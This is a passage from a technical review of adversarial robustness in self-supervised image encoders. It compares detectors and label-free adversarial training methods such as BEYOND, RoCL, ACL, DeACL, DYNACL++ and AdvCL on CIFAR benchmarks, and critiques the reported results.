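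Moayeri and Feizi gave their attacker full access to the classifier and to SimCat. They ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 on images that had already been attacked, which reduced the share that SimCat detected to 39.3%. They then trained SimCat repeatedly on images that had evaded it. This left the encoder unchanged, took about fifteen minutes, and raised the share detected to 71.7% without reducing accuracy in the ordinary test. But they tested it with the same kind of attack they used in training, so a different attack might evade it more often.

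He, Yang and colleagues tested BEYOND more thoroughly. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

L(classifier) + average over copies of L(second network) − α · (average similarity of the copies to the attacked image).

Both losses L are low when the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The last term keeps the copies similar to the image, and α sets its weight. On CIFAR-10, BEYOND's AUC was 82.0% with α = 0, when the attacker ignored the similarity test, and 63.9% with α = 1, the most effective setting for the attacker. The attack was much less successful on CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell only to 88.5%.

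The attack with α = 0 already targets the second network's labels, so He, Yang and colleagues rightly conclude from its result that detection doesn't depend only on perturbations failing to transfer. But on CIFAR-10, much of the remaining protection disappeared once the attack also accounted for the similarity test.

They also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool the classifier while evading the detector. One version removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal, and another targets either the classifier or the detector at each step. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate, where an attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier and escapes detection.

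| Defence | Budget 0.01, orthogonal | Budget 0.01, selective | Budget 8/255, orthogonal | Budget 8/255, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND, ordinary classifier | 88.4% | 79.6% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| BEYOND, adversarially trained classifier | 96.3% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 91.5% |

At the smaller budget (about 2.6/255), BEYOND did much better than the other detectors tested, the best of which scored 62.6% under the orthogonal version and 17.0% under the selective one. At 8/255, BEYOND with an ordinary classifier offers very little protection. It stopped only 8.0% of attacks, while rejecting 5% of images at random would stop 5%. When He, Yang and colleagues allowed 50% false alarms, robust accuracy was 48.2% and 40.4%, worse than rejecting half the images at random. The attack had made the detector rate perturbed images as more normal than clean ones.

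The high scores with an adversarially trained classifier are hard to believe. He, Yang and colleagues also tested BEYOND with four such classifiers under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and robust accuracy was 81.3% to 84.4%. An attacker who knows about the detector could also use AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy of any of these combinations is at most 84.4%. Unless the 94.5% comes from a much more robust classifier or a different way of counting, Orthogonal-PGD must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. BEYOND seems to help these classifiers against AutoAttack, since they scored only 62.2% to 66.2% without it, but its value against a well-tuned adaptive attack is unknown.

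### Whether the attacker's goals conflict

He, Yang and colleagues argue that BEYOND is hard to evade because its two tests conflict. The attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of the copies, but a small one to keep their features similar to the image's. Both tests use the same encoder, so their gradients should partly cancel out.

Some of their results support this. An attack on one test could defeat a detector that used only that test, but attacking both together was harder at the same budget of 16/255. Label agreement worked better for small perturbations, and feature similarity for large ones.

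However, the mathematical argument treats the similarity test as if it compared the copies with the original clean image. In that case, keeping them similar would indeed require a small perturbation. BEYOND actually compares the copies with the attacked image, whose features have also moved. With R for the encoder and projection head together, the difference is roughly

R(W(x + δ)) − R(x + δ) ≈ ∇R(x)(Wδ − δ).

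This can be close to zero even when the perturbation moves both sets of features far, as long as it moves them in the same direction by the same amount. So the two goals need not conflict, although it may be hard to find a perturbation that works for all 50 copies at a small budget. He, Yang and colleagues found that both goals can be met when the budget is large enough, and that their attack completely defeats BEYOND at budgets above 16/255.

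Their measurements of the conflict are not very convincing either. In the 2022 version, they report that the two gradients cancel out 55.7% of the time at the smallest budget and 48.5% at the largest, with a step size of 0.01. If these figures are the share of input values where the gradients have opposite signs, two unrelated gradients would do so for about 50% of values. In that case, the two goals look nearly independent, with at most a slight conflict at small budgets.

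No independent attack on BEYOND is known, so the evidence about informed attackers comes from its designers. Their results show that it can't protect an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. It may still be useful against attackers who don't know which encoder it uses. However, He, Yang and colleagues chose SimSiam partly because its trained weights are easy to obtain, and an attacker can download the same weights. A privately trained encoder would force the attacker to use a substitute. Detection would then depend on how well perturbations transfer between two self-supervised networks, and they are likely to transfer better there than between a supervised network and a self-supervised one.

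## The case that robustness has to be trained in

Nearest-neighbour votes and detectors leave the encoder unchanged, and they fail once an attacker can manipulate its features. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, an attacker can easily do this to any encoder not trained against attacks. Gupta and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on a supervised and a self-supervised network, and both scored 0.0%. On this evidence, ordinary training gives no useful robustness with or without labels, and an encoder has to learn it from attacked images.

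Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues designed it needs labels, because the attack raises the loss of a classifier. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed the need for labels by using instance discrimination both to build the attack and to train against it, a method they call Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL).

### Making an image pass for another

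The instance-wise attack makes the encoder mistake an altered version of one image for a version of another. Let t(x) and t′(x) be two random versions of an image x, with versions of other images as negatives. The attacker looks for the perturbation

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_con( t(x) + δ, t′(x), negatives ),

where L_con is the contrastive loss. The search is ordinary PGD with this loss in place of the classification loss.

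The gradient of InfoNCE shows where such an attack pushes the image. Let z be the features of the attacked version, k₊ those of its partner and kᵢ those of the negatives. Let p₊ and pᵢ be the probabilities that the softmax gives them. If we ignore the fixed length of z, then

∂L/∂z = (1/τ) · [ Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ − (1 − p₊)k₊ ],

with the sum over the negatives. The attack therefore moves the image away from its partner and towards the negatives, and the most similar negatives pull hardest. At a temperature of 0.1, one with a similarity of 0.6 has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.4.

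Some of the closest negatives will be false negatives, meaning images of the same class. An attack that makes one cat's features resemble another cat's is partly wasted, because a classifier would still label the image correctly. This is a limited problem, because training aims to keep the features of every perturbed version close to those of the clean image. If training succeeds, no attack within the budget can move an image's features far, whatever the attacker's goal. This is stricter than classification requires, because it also prevents harmless changes within a class.

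Kim and colleagues found that perturbations that confuse an image's identity also confuse its class. Instance-wise perturbations computed on a RoCL network reduced the accuracy of a supervised, adversarially trained network from 81.63% to 47.25%, close to the 44.50% under a direct PGD attack. They reduced a TRADES network's accuracy to 46.22%, below the 48.01% under direct PGD. A transferred attack should not be stronger than a direct one, so either the direct attack was weak or something else, such as random cropping, also made the transferred images harder to classify.

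### One training step

The training objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the contrastive loss inside:

min over θ of the average, over images x, of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_con( t(x) + δ, t′(x), negatives ) ].

For each batch of images, RoCL goes through four steps:

1. Make two random versions of every image, t(x) and t′(x).
2. Hold the encoder's weights fixed and run PGD on t(x) to raise the contrastive loss, within a budget of 8/255. Call the result t(x)ᵃ.
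3. Compute a loss that treats both t′(x) and the attacked copy as positive partners of t(x), and add a second term that starts from the attacked copy:

   L = L_con( t(x), {t′(x), t(x)ᵃ}, negatives ) + λ · L_con( t(x)ᵃ, t′(x), negatives ).

4. Update the encoder and projection head to lower L.

Step 2 pushes each image towards its neighbours, and step 4 trains the encoder to bring it back. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and measure what the encoder has learned. Kim and colleagues trained this classifier on either clean or attacked images and tested it with PGD at 8/255.

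| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 92.69% | 0.07% |
| RoCL, classifier trained on clean images | 83.71% | 40.27% | 85.99% | 43.56% |
| RoCL, classifier trained on attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% | 80.79% | 45.33% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 84.03% | 46.76% |
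| TRADES, with labels | 77.03% | 48.01% | 82.10% | 53.49% |

RoCL raises accuracy under attack from almost nothing to within a few points of supervised adversarial training, but it lowers clean accuracy by about seven points. Training the linear classifier on attacked images improves robustness by up to seven more points. Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.05 points when they did the same with an ordinary BYOL encoder, so this step seems to work only if the features are already fairly stable. Kim and colleagues describe RoCL with this classifier as better than standard supervised adversarial training, which is true for the ResNet-18 but not for the ResNet-50.

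The result depends on the loss that the attack raises during training. Replacing the contrastive loss with cosine similarity gave a robust accuracy of 9.30%, and Manhattan distance gave 21.05%. Squared distance gave 40.12%, about the same as the contrastive loss, with a higher clean accuracy of 88.35%. The negatives therefore don't seem essential to the attack, even though they help determine the direction of the perturbation in the contrastive version.

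### Two sets of normalisation

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method at about the same time, called ACL. They tried three ways of forming positive pairs. In one, the attack perturbs both versions of an image, and in another it perturbs only one of them. The third, called dual stream, uses a clean pair and an attacked pair side by side and adds their losses:

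L = L_con( t(x), t′(x) ) + L_con( t(x) + δ, t′(x) + δ′ ).

Jiang and colleagues compared the options after further adversarial training with labels, which narrows the differences. The dual stream had the highest robust accuracy at 52.82%, followed by the half-attacked pair at 52.11% and the fully attacked pair at 50.12%. The fully attacked pair also had the lowest clean accuracy. They think that requiring agreement only in the worst case harms the features, and that the dual stream's clean pair prevents this.

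When a network processes clean and attacked images together, a single set of batch normalisation values suits neither, because the two kinds of image produce different average activations. ACL keeps two sets, one for each kind, and shares all the other weights. With a single set, the dual stream's robust accuracy after the same further training fell from 52.82% to 40.10%.

Users must choose one of the two sets when they apply the encoder. The table shows how this choice affects a frozen ACL encoder on CIFAR-10.

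| Normalisation values | Linear classifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| For clean images | Clean images | 91.02% | 0.20% |
| For clean images | Attacked images | 82.63% | 0.28% |
| For attacked images | Clean images | 79.76% | 30.31% |
| For attacked images | Attacked images | 74.22% | 44.22% |

The normalisation values are a fraction of one percent of the numbers in a ResNet-18, yet changing them makes a robust encoder about as fragile as SimCLR. The shared weights are the same in both cases and were trained against attacks for a thousand epochs. Even an adversarially trained encoder therefore loses nearly all of its protection if a user loads the wrong set of normalisation values.

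### What stronger attacks left of these results

Kim et al. and Jiang et al. tested their methods mainly with PGD. Three later teams tested both methods with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gupta et al. apparently used a ResNet-50, and the other two teams used a ResNet-18: Zhang, Zhang et al. (2022) in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, and Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

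| Tested by | RoCL, PGD | RoCL, AutoAttack | ACL, PGD | ACL, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 43.6% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 39.54% | 23.38% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| Luo and colleagues | not given | 26.12% | 40.44% | 37.62% |

The three teams' results for ACL agree to within about two points, so label-free training can clearly produce real robustness. Their figures are well above the 30.31% that Jiang and colleagues measured under PGD with a classifier trained on clean images. A stronger attack cannot raise accuracy, so the later teams must have trained the encoder or the classifier differently.

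Two of the three teams found that AutoAttack cuts RoCL's accuracy to about a quarter. Only Gupta and colleagues found that it holds up, and their result is doubtful. They report averages over five training runs, but their clean accuracy and all four of their PGD results for RoCL match, to the last rounded digit, those that Kim and colleagues had published for a ResNet-50. Five new runs would be very unlikely to reproduce these numbers exactly. The larger network might explain part of the gap between the teams' results, but under PGD it was only about three points better than the smaller one.

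In Kim and colleagues' own tests, doubling the ℓ2 budget from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced RoCL's accuracy only from 66.39% to 63.82%, while the accuracy of supervised adversarial training fell from 72.26% to 59.26%. RoCL's small drop suggests that the attack was failing to find perturbations that work. Kim and colleagues also checked that extra PGD steps made little difference (40.27% after 20 steps and 39.74% after 100), but more steps don't help an attack that is moving in the wrong direction. Their claim that RoCL resists types of attack not used in training depends on the same PGD tests, so it needs checking with stronger attacks.

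Gupta and colleagues also added their false negative cancellation to RoCL and ACL, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. These gains are small compared with the 40-point gap between either method and ordinary training in the same table. Whether training includes attacks apparently matters much more than how it spaces the images apart.

### When the attacked copy is a poor partner

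RoCL and ACL both pull an image's features towards those of its attacked copies, although the attack has made those copies look like other images to the encoder. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) calls the result identity confusion. Suppose the attack changes a picture of a cat so that its features nearly match those of a picture of a dog. InfoNCE treats both members of a positive pair alike, so the update pulls the attacked copy back towards the clean cat but also pulls the clean cat towards the copy, and so towards the dog.

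The remedy in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* is a loss called A-InfoNCE, which treats the clean image and its attacked copy differently. One version counts the attacked copy as an inferior positive, which pulls less strongly on the clean image. The other counts attacked copies as hard negatives, which are difficult to tell from the image they are compared with. Both versions improved existing methods of adversarial contrastive training.

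IntNaCl (2022) derives losses of this family from neighbourhood component analysis, an older technique that chooses a random neighbour for each image, with closer images more likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the features so that the neighbour usually has the right label. For vectors of length 1, the probabilities of choosing each neighbour have the same form as the weights in Wu and colleagues' neighbour vote. If we replace the label with the identity of the image, the probability of choosing a right neighbour becomes the InfoNCE softmax.

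Seen this way, the instance-wise attack targets a smooth nearest-neighbour classifier in which every image is its own class. Training against it resembles ASK training with single images in place of classes. The derivation explains why the losses have this form and makes it easier to see what changes when a designer adds positives or reweights negatives. It does not guarantee robustness, which still depends on how well the attack explores the permitted perturbations.

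### Separating the two tasks

Adversarial contrastive training is slow. Training without labels takes more passes through the data than supervised training, and each pass takes longer because the trainer has to attack every image. Zhang and colleagues give typical factors of 10 for the extra passes and 7 for the attacks, so training takes 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training. Learning without labels first and training against attacks afterward would take about 10 + 7 = 17 times as long.

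Their method, DeACL, does this in two stages:

1. Train an encoder f₁ with SimCLR in the usual way, without attacks, then freeze it.
2. Train a second encoder f₂ to give each clean image x the features f₁(x), and to give an attacked version xᵃ the same features as the clean one. With D for the cosine distance, the loss is

   D( f₂(x), f₁(x) ) + 2 · D( f₂(xᵃ), f₂(x) ).

The attack in the second stage moves f₂(xᵃ) as far as possible from f₁(x), so the frozen encoder's features serve as labels. Zhang and colleagues report that DeACL took 0.45 days to train on one graphics card, compared with 2.65 for ACL and 3.18 for RoCL. DeACL was also more robust, with 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvCL, which is also guided by an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, reached 42.57% and took 12.6 days.

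In DeACL, the first encoder has practically no robustness at this budget, yet it supplies all the targets for the second. Since the second encoder is trained to place clean images where the first one did, the arrangement of the images can't be the main reason the first is so easy to attack. The two encoders differ in how far a small change in the pixels moves the features.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the method used to train the first encoder. MoCo v2 did best under AutoAttack (46.29%), followed by SimCLR (45.31%), BYOL (44.14%), VICReg (43.65%) and Barlow Twins (41.31%). MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which use negative pairs, did slightly better than the other three, which don't. If the spacing that comes from false negatives were a serious handicap, one would expect them to do worse. However, the differences are small, and each method seems to have been run only once.

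Adding a contrastive term with negative pairs in the second stage lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 34.18%. The targets already keep different images apart, so the extra repulsion is unnecessary. Accuracy was about as low, at 34.77%, with a small weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights from growing large). RoCL and ACL both use that small value, which suits ordinary contrastive training, so part of their deficit may come from settings not adjusted for attacks.

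Another way to save time is to change the contrastive method. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (2020) introduced AMOC, which builds on MoCo and its stored negatives. When the classifier was trained on attacked images, AMOC with 200 epochs and batches of 256 did about as well as ACL with 1,000 epochs and batches of 512. Zhang and colleagues doubt that momentum contrast explains the advantage, because MoCo v2 and SimCLR performed similarly with the same adversarial stage.

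The computational burden is most serious on ImageNet. At five attack steps per image, 200 epochs on its 1.28 million images would need about 1.28 billion gradient computations for the attacks alone. Xu and colleagues addressed this with robustness-aware coreset selection. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the method as a search for an informative subset of the images, so that the trainer does not have to attack all of them. If training used a tenth of the images per epoch, the attacks would take a tenth of the time, not counting the time needed to choose the subset. The encoder may, however, remain vulnerable to attacks on the kinds of image that the subset leaves out.

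### Alterations that are too strong

Ordinary instance discrimination needs aggressive crops and colour changes, which make images of the same class overlap. Luo and colleagues found that these alterations damage adversarial training.

The encoder learns to resist attacks on tight, recoloured crops but is tested on whole pictures. The alterations used in contrastive training put the training images six times as far from the test images as the mild ones used in supervised adversarial training, by a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images.

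The other reason is that strong alterations can make images of different classes inseparable. A network can classify two images of different classes correctly under every attack at 8/255 only if they differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value. Otherwise an attacker could turn both into the same picture. CIFAR-10 images of different classes still meet this condition after mild alterations. With aggressive cropping, however, a black corner of one picture can be identical to a black corner of a picture from another class, and the encoder is still trained to tell the two apart.

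Luo and colleagues describe the strength of the alterations by a number s between 0 and 1. At s = 1, a crop may keep as little as 10% of the picture, and at s = 0 the only alteration is a mirror flip. ACL uses full strength and scored 37.62% under AutoAttack. Halving the strength raised this to 41.79% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. The robust score was still below the 46.23% of supervised adversarial training.

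No fixed strength was good enough, so they made it fall during training. In their method, DYNACL, the strength at epoch t is

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T,

where T is the number of epochs, K is the length of each stage, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The encoder first learns which images are alike from strong alterations, then adapts its robustness to nearly unaltered pictures. The weight of the attacked pair in the loss also rises, from equal to the clean pair's at the start to more than four times as much at the end.

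An extended version, DYNACL++, adds a short final stage that clusters the images by their clean features and runs about 25 epochs of supervised adversarial training with the clusters as classes. This addresses a mismatch that the schedule doesn't fix, since the encoder is trained to make each image's identity robust but is tested on the image's class. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.04% with the schedule alone, 43.24% with the clusters alone, and 46.46% with both.

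The experiments with DeACL support the diagnosis. DeACL uses strong alterations in its first stage and weak ones in its second. When Zhang and colleagues applied strong alterations to the attacked images in the second stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 7.62%. Two teams therefore used strong alterations first and weak ones when training for robustness, and they reached almost the same score with different methods.

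Luo and colleagues also noticed that supervised adversarial training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12% in robustness on test images. DYNACL was still improving after 2,000 epochs, though training that long takes a lot of compute.

### How the layers change

Ghofrani and colleagues found that adversarial training keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar, whether or not the training uses labels. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images relate to each other in two sets of features. CKA can therefore compare any two layers, even if they have different numbers of features.

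With ordinary training, the last layers of the supervised and supervised contrastive networks differed more from their earlier layers than the self-supervised network's did. Adversarial training made the layers within each network more alike. When Ghofrani and colleagues then continued adversarial training with labels, distant layers of the self-supervised network became even more alike, and its accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images. The two supervised networks changed little.

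They conclude that adversarial training leads networks towards a universal set of features, whatever the training method. The comparison of clean and attacked images does not establish this, because two networks can each be stable under attack and still respond to different things in a picture. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that adversarial training works by limiting how far an attack can move the features, which does not require labels. This finding also fits the results of DeACL.

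### Compared with training on labels

For the fairest comparison, every result in the table is for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a linear classifier trained on clean images. The DeACL figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Luo and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.23% | 58.98% | 23.27% |
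| ACL (2020) | 79.32% | 37.62% | 45.34% | 15.68% |
| DeACL (2022) | 80.17% | 45.31% | 52.79% | 20.34% |
| DYNACL++ (2023) | 79.81% | 46.46% | 52.26% | 20.05% |

Luo and colleagues present DYNACL++ as the first label-free method to beat supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is 0.23 points higher, a difference of 23 test images in 10,000 that is well within chance, and its clean accuracy is four and a half points lower. On CIFAR-100, it is behind on both measures. A tie on CIFAR-10 is still remarkable for an encoder trained without labels. On STL-10, where labels are scarce, DYNACL++ is far ahead, at 47.21% to 29.21%.

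More recent work has improved speed more than robustness. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) replaces the two versions of each image with 16 random crops. Its loss pulls the features of each crop towards the average of all 16 and discourages redundant features, so it needs no negative pairs. The full method, CF-AMC-SSL, adds "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, which took 97 minutes, had 33.34% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained SimCLR had 16.81% after 934 minutes of training.

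That baseline is weak, since ACL scores over 40% in the same kind of test. DYNACL++ reached 49.21% under 20 steps of PGD and DeACL 53.95%, so CF-AMC-SSL is newer but much less robust. The teams' PGD settings may differ, but probably not by enough to explain gaps of about 16 and 21 points. The advantage of CF-AMC-SSL is that it needs little computing time, whereas Luo and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics card for DYNACL++.

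The supervised baseline in these comparisons is also old, essentially the 2017 recipe of Mądry and colleagues on a small network. The top model on RobustBench scores 27 points higher than DYNACL++ under AutoAttack, but it is much larger and also learned from 300 million synthetic images, so the gap doesn't measure the value of labels. Measuring that would require training a label-free encoder of the same size on the same images. Synthetic images would suit label-free methods well, since they need only pictures, but attacking hundreds of millions of images without labels to simplify the task would take considerable compute.

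## Whether self-supervised pretraining helps when the final model is trained against attacks

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training without labels now performs about as well as adversarial training with labels. Someone who has labels can also combine the two by adding a self-supervised task as an extra loss during adversarial training, starting adversarial training from a self-supervised pretrained model, or using self-supervision to reduce the number of labels needed. Papers often cite evidence for one of these benefits as if it supported the others, but the experiments differ in their tasks, data and baselines.

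### Rotation prediction as an extra loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a simple self-supervised task, rotation prediction rather than instance discrimination, to supervised adversarial training. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a small extra output layer predicted the angle. A network can often recognise a zebra from its texture, but it needs the shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down, so they expected the task to make the network rely less on texture.

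The loss for an image x with label y is

L = L_class( PGD(x), y ) + 0.5 · L_rotation( PGD(x) ),

where PGD(x) is the attacked image and L_rotation is the average error over the four angles. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the networks with PGD at 8/255. Plain adversarial training gave 44.8% accuracy, and adding the rotation task gave 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell slightly from 84.2% to 83.5%. The results were the same with 20 and 100 attack steps, and a gradient-free attack gave no sign of gradient masking. The gain grew with the budget over the range they tried, from 4/255 to 10/255.

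During training, the attack raised both the classification loss and the rotation loss. The results were similar when the attack raised only the classification loss, so the benefit seems to come from learning to predict rotations rather than from training against a different attack.

Adding rotations raised robust accuracy by 5.6 percentage points over plain adversarial training, but by only 1.22 points over TRADES. TRADES alone was about 6.6 points better than plain adversarial training, so the two improvements largely overlap.

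*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports a less favourable pattern, in which a self-supervised loss helps against small perturbations but can reduce robustness to larger ones. It also finds that models are most robust when trained on attacks that raise both losses, which Hendrycks and colleagues had found unnecessary. The benefit of an extra task therefore depends on the rest of the training setup.

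### Pretraining as a starting point

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) pretrained models on a self-supervised task and then trained them on labels. This is a different team from the one that tested the vote of 75 neighbours. The self-supervised tasks were rotation prediction, Jigsaw (working out how the pieces of an image were shuffled) and Selfie (choosing the patch that fills a hidden part of an image). The team pretrained models both with and without attacks on the self-supervised task.

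The table shows CIFAR-10 results after a second stage of training, in which the whole network was adversarially trained on labels. Both stages used the same images, and the test was a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The last column gives the number of epochs in the second stage.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
| Selfie, ordinary | 85.56% | 50.42% | 60 |
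| Rotation, ordinary | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Jigsaw, ordinary | 85.18% | 50.94% | 46 |
| Selfie, with attacks | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Rotation, with attacks | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
| Jigsaw, with attacks | 84.50% | 49.61% | 48 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the 3.83-point gain from Selfie pretraining with attacks, but rotation pretraining without attacks gains 3.73. Averaged over the three tasks, pretraining without attacks does slightly better than pretraining with them (50.8% versus 50.4%). If the network will go through full adversarial training anyway, there seems to be no point in also attacking it during pretraining.

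Without a final stage of training against attacks, the robustness mostly disappears. When Chen and colleagues pretrained with attacks and then trained the whole network in the ordinary way, accuracy under PGD was 0.00% for all three tasks. When they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the rest in the ordinary way, accuracy was between 2.68% and 18.22%.

Even the gain of three to four points may partly reflect how Chen and colleagues chose when to stop training. Adversarially trained networks tend to become less robust on test images if training goes on too long. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that, of the many remedies tested, only adding unlabelled data through semi-supervised learning did better than stopping early. Chen and colleagues chose the stopping point by clean accuracy, which can keep rising while robustness falls.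 They therefore stopped the network without pretraining after 99 epochs and the pretrained ones after 45 to 60. The network without pretraining had more time to overfit, so the benefit of pretraining is probably smaller than the table shows.

The epoch count also excludes pretraining, so the smaller number saves training time only for people who can reuse an existing encoder.

Rotation prediction worked about as well in pretraining as in joint training. Compared with the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial pretraining on rotations gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy and 0.74 points less accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy was 1 to 6.5 points higher under twelve kinds of attack that were not used to train either network.

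Chen and colleagues got their best result, 54.64%, by averaging the predictions of three networks, one pretrained on each task. They suggest that the tasks leave the networks with different weaknesses, since a perturbation that fools one network often fails on another. Averaging three networks trained from scratch might help for the same reason, so the gain from averaging is weak evidence that pretraining helps.

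### Why robustness gets lost, and AdvCL

These experiments used older self-supervised tasks. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested instance discrimination. The goal was an encoder robust enough that users could put an ordinary linear classifier on top without ever running an attack themselves.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the difference between the pretraining and classification tasks. Pretraining teaches the encoder to recognise an individual image under attack, but this does not guarantee that the classifier will have the features it needs to separate classes under attack. For example, even if pretraining limits how far an attack can move an image's features, the features of cats and dogs may lie so close together that a short movement carries a cat across the boundary that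 a linear classifier later draws between them.

Their method, AdvCL, changes both the images that the encoder compares and the task that it learns:

1. An encoder that someone has already trained computes features for all the images, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into K groups. The group number serves as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the missing class label.
2. For each image x, AdvCL makes four versions: two ordinary random alterations, an attacked version x + δ of the whole image, and a version that contains only the high frequencies.
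3. A contrastive loss draws all four versions together and pushes other images away. The attack chooses δ to raise this loss.
4. A second attack tries to make the network predict the wrong pseudo-label, and the network learns to resist it. This loss has a weight of 0.2.

High frequencies are the parts of an image that change quickly from pixel to pixel, such as edges and fine texture. AdvCL isolates them by computing the image's Fourier transform, setting the low frequencies to zero and transforming back. Fan and colleagues include them because earlier work had linked them to good accuracy on new images, and because attackers tend to concentrate their changes there. It isn't obvious that including them should help, because it also encourages the encoder to use the part of the image that attackers change most.

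Their own experiments suggest that the high frequencies matter little. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with an ordinary linear classifier under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. All versions use the pseudo-labels.

| Versions that the contrastive loss compares | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 77.07% | 42.12% |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 74.22% | 43.51% |
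| Attacked whole image, two clean crops | 80.17% | 50.19% |
| The same, plus low frequencies | 79.83% | 49.51% |
| The same, plus high frequencies | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Attacking the whole image instead of a randomly altered crop gains seven to eight points, while the high frequencies add only 0.26 points. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' later finding that strong alterations interfere with adversarial training.

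Without the pseudo-labels, accuracy under PGD drops about 1.6 points, to 48.89%. For the main results, Fan and colleagues made the pseudo-labels with a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, which gives AdvCL indirect access to over a million extra images. But the extra images probably explain little of AdvCL's success, because accuracy was still 50.10% with an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 and pseudo-labels from ten groups.

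### Linear and full fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues then compared AdvCL with earlier methods under AutoAttack, first by freezing the encoder and training an ordinary linear classifier, and second by adversarially training the whole network on labels. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RoCL and ACL are the adversarial forms of instance discrimination from 2020, and AP-DPE is a version of Chen and colleagues' pretraining that combines all three tasks.

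| Pretraining with attacks | Linear, clean | Linear, AutoAttack | Full, clean | Full, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.77% | 42.22% | 79.86% | 46.19% |
| AP-DPE | 78.30% | 16.07% | 81.19% | 48.13% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 28.38% | 81.01% | 47.88% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 39.13% | 82.19% | 49.27% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 42.57% | 83.62% | 49.77% |

(Zhang and colleagues' figures for RoCL and ACL, quoted earlier, match these exactly except that RoCL has 23.38% under AutoAttack instead of 28.38%. They probably copied the results and mistyped one digit, in which case they are not an independent test.)

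The choice of self-supervised method makes a difference of 26 points with a linear classifier, but less than two after full adversarial training. Rotation, Jigsaw and Selfie together are therefore nearly as good a starting point for that training as instance discrimination, although their frozen features were far less robust. The final training apparently supplies most of the robustness, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

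Even so, all four self-supervised starting points beat the supervised one after full training, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. This is better evidence for pretraining than Chen and colleagues' comparison, because AutoAttack is a stronger test and the supervised baseline matches the 46.23% that Luo and colleagues measured for supervised adversarial training. AdvCL had a similar lead on CIFAR-100 (24.72% to 21.61%).

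AdvCL's tiny lead with a linear classifier is less convincing, because the supervised baseline it beat scored 42.22%. Luo and colleagues used the same kind of network and classifier, and their supervised baseline scored four points higher, which is also above AdvCL's score.

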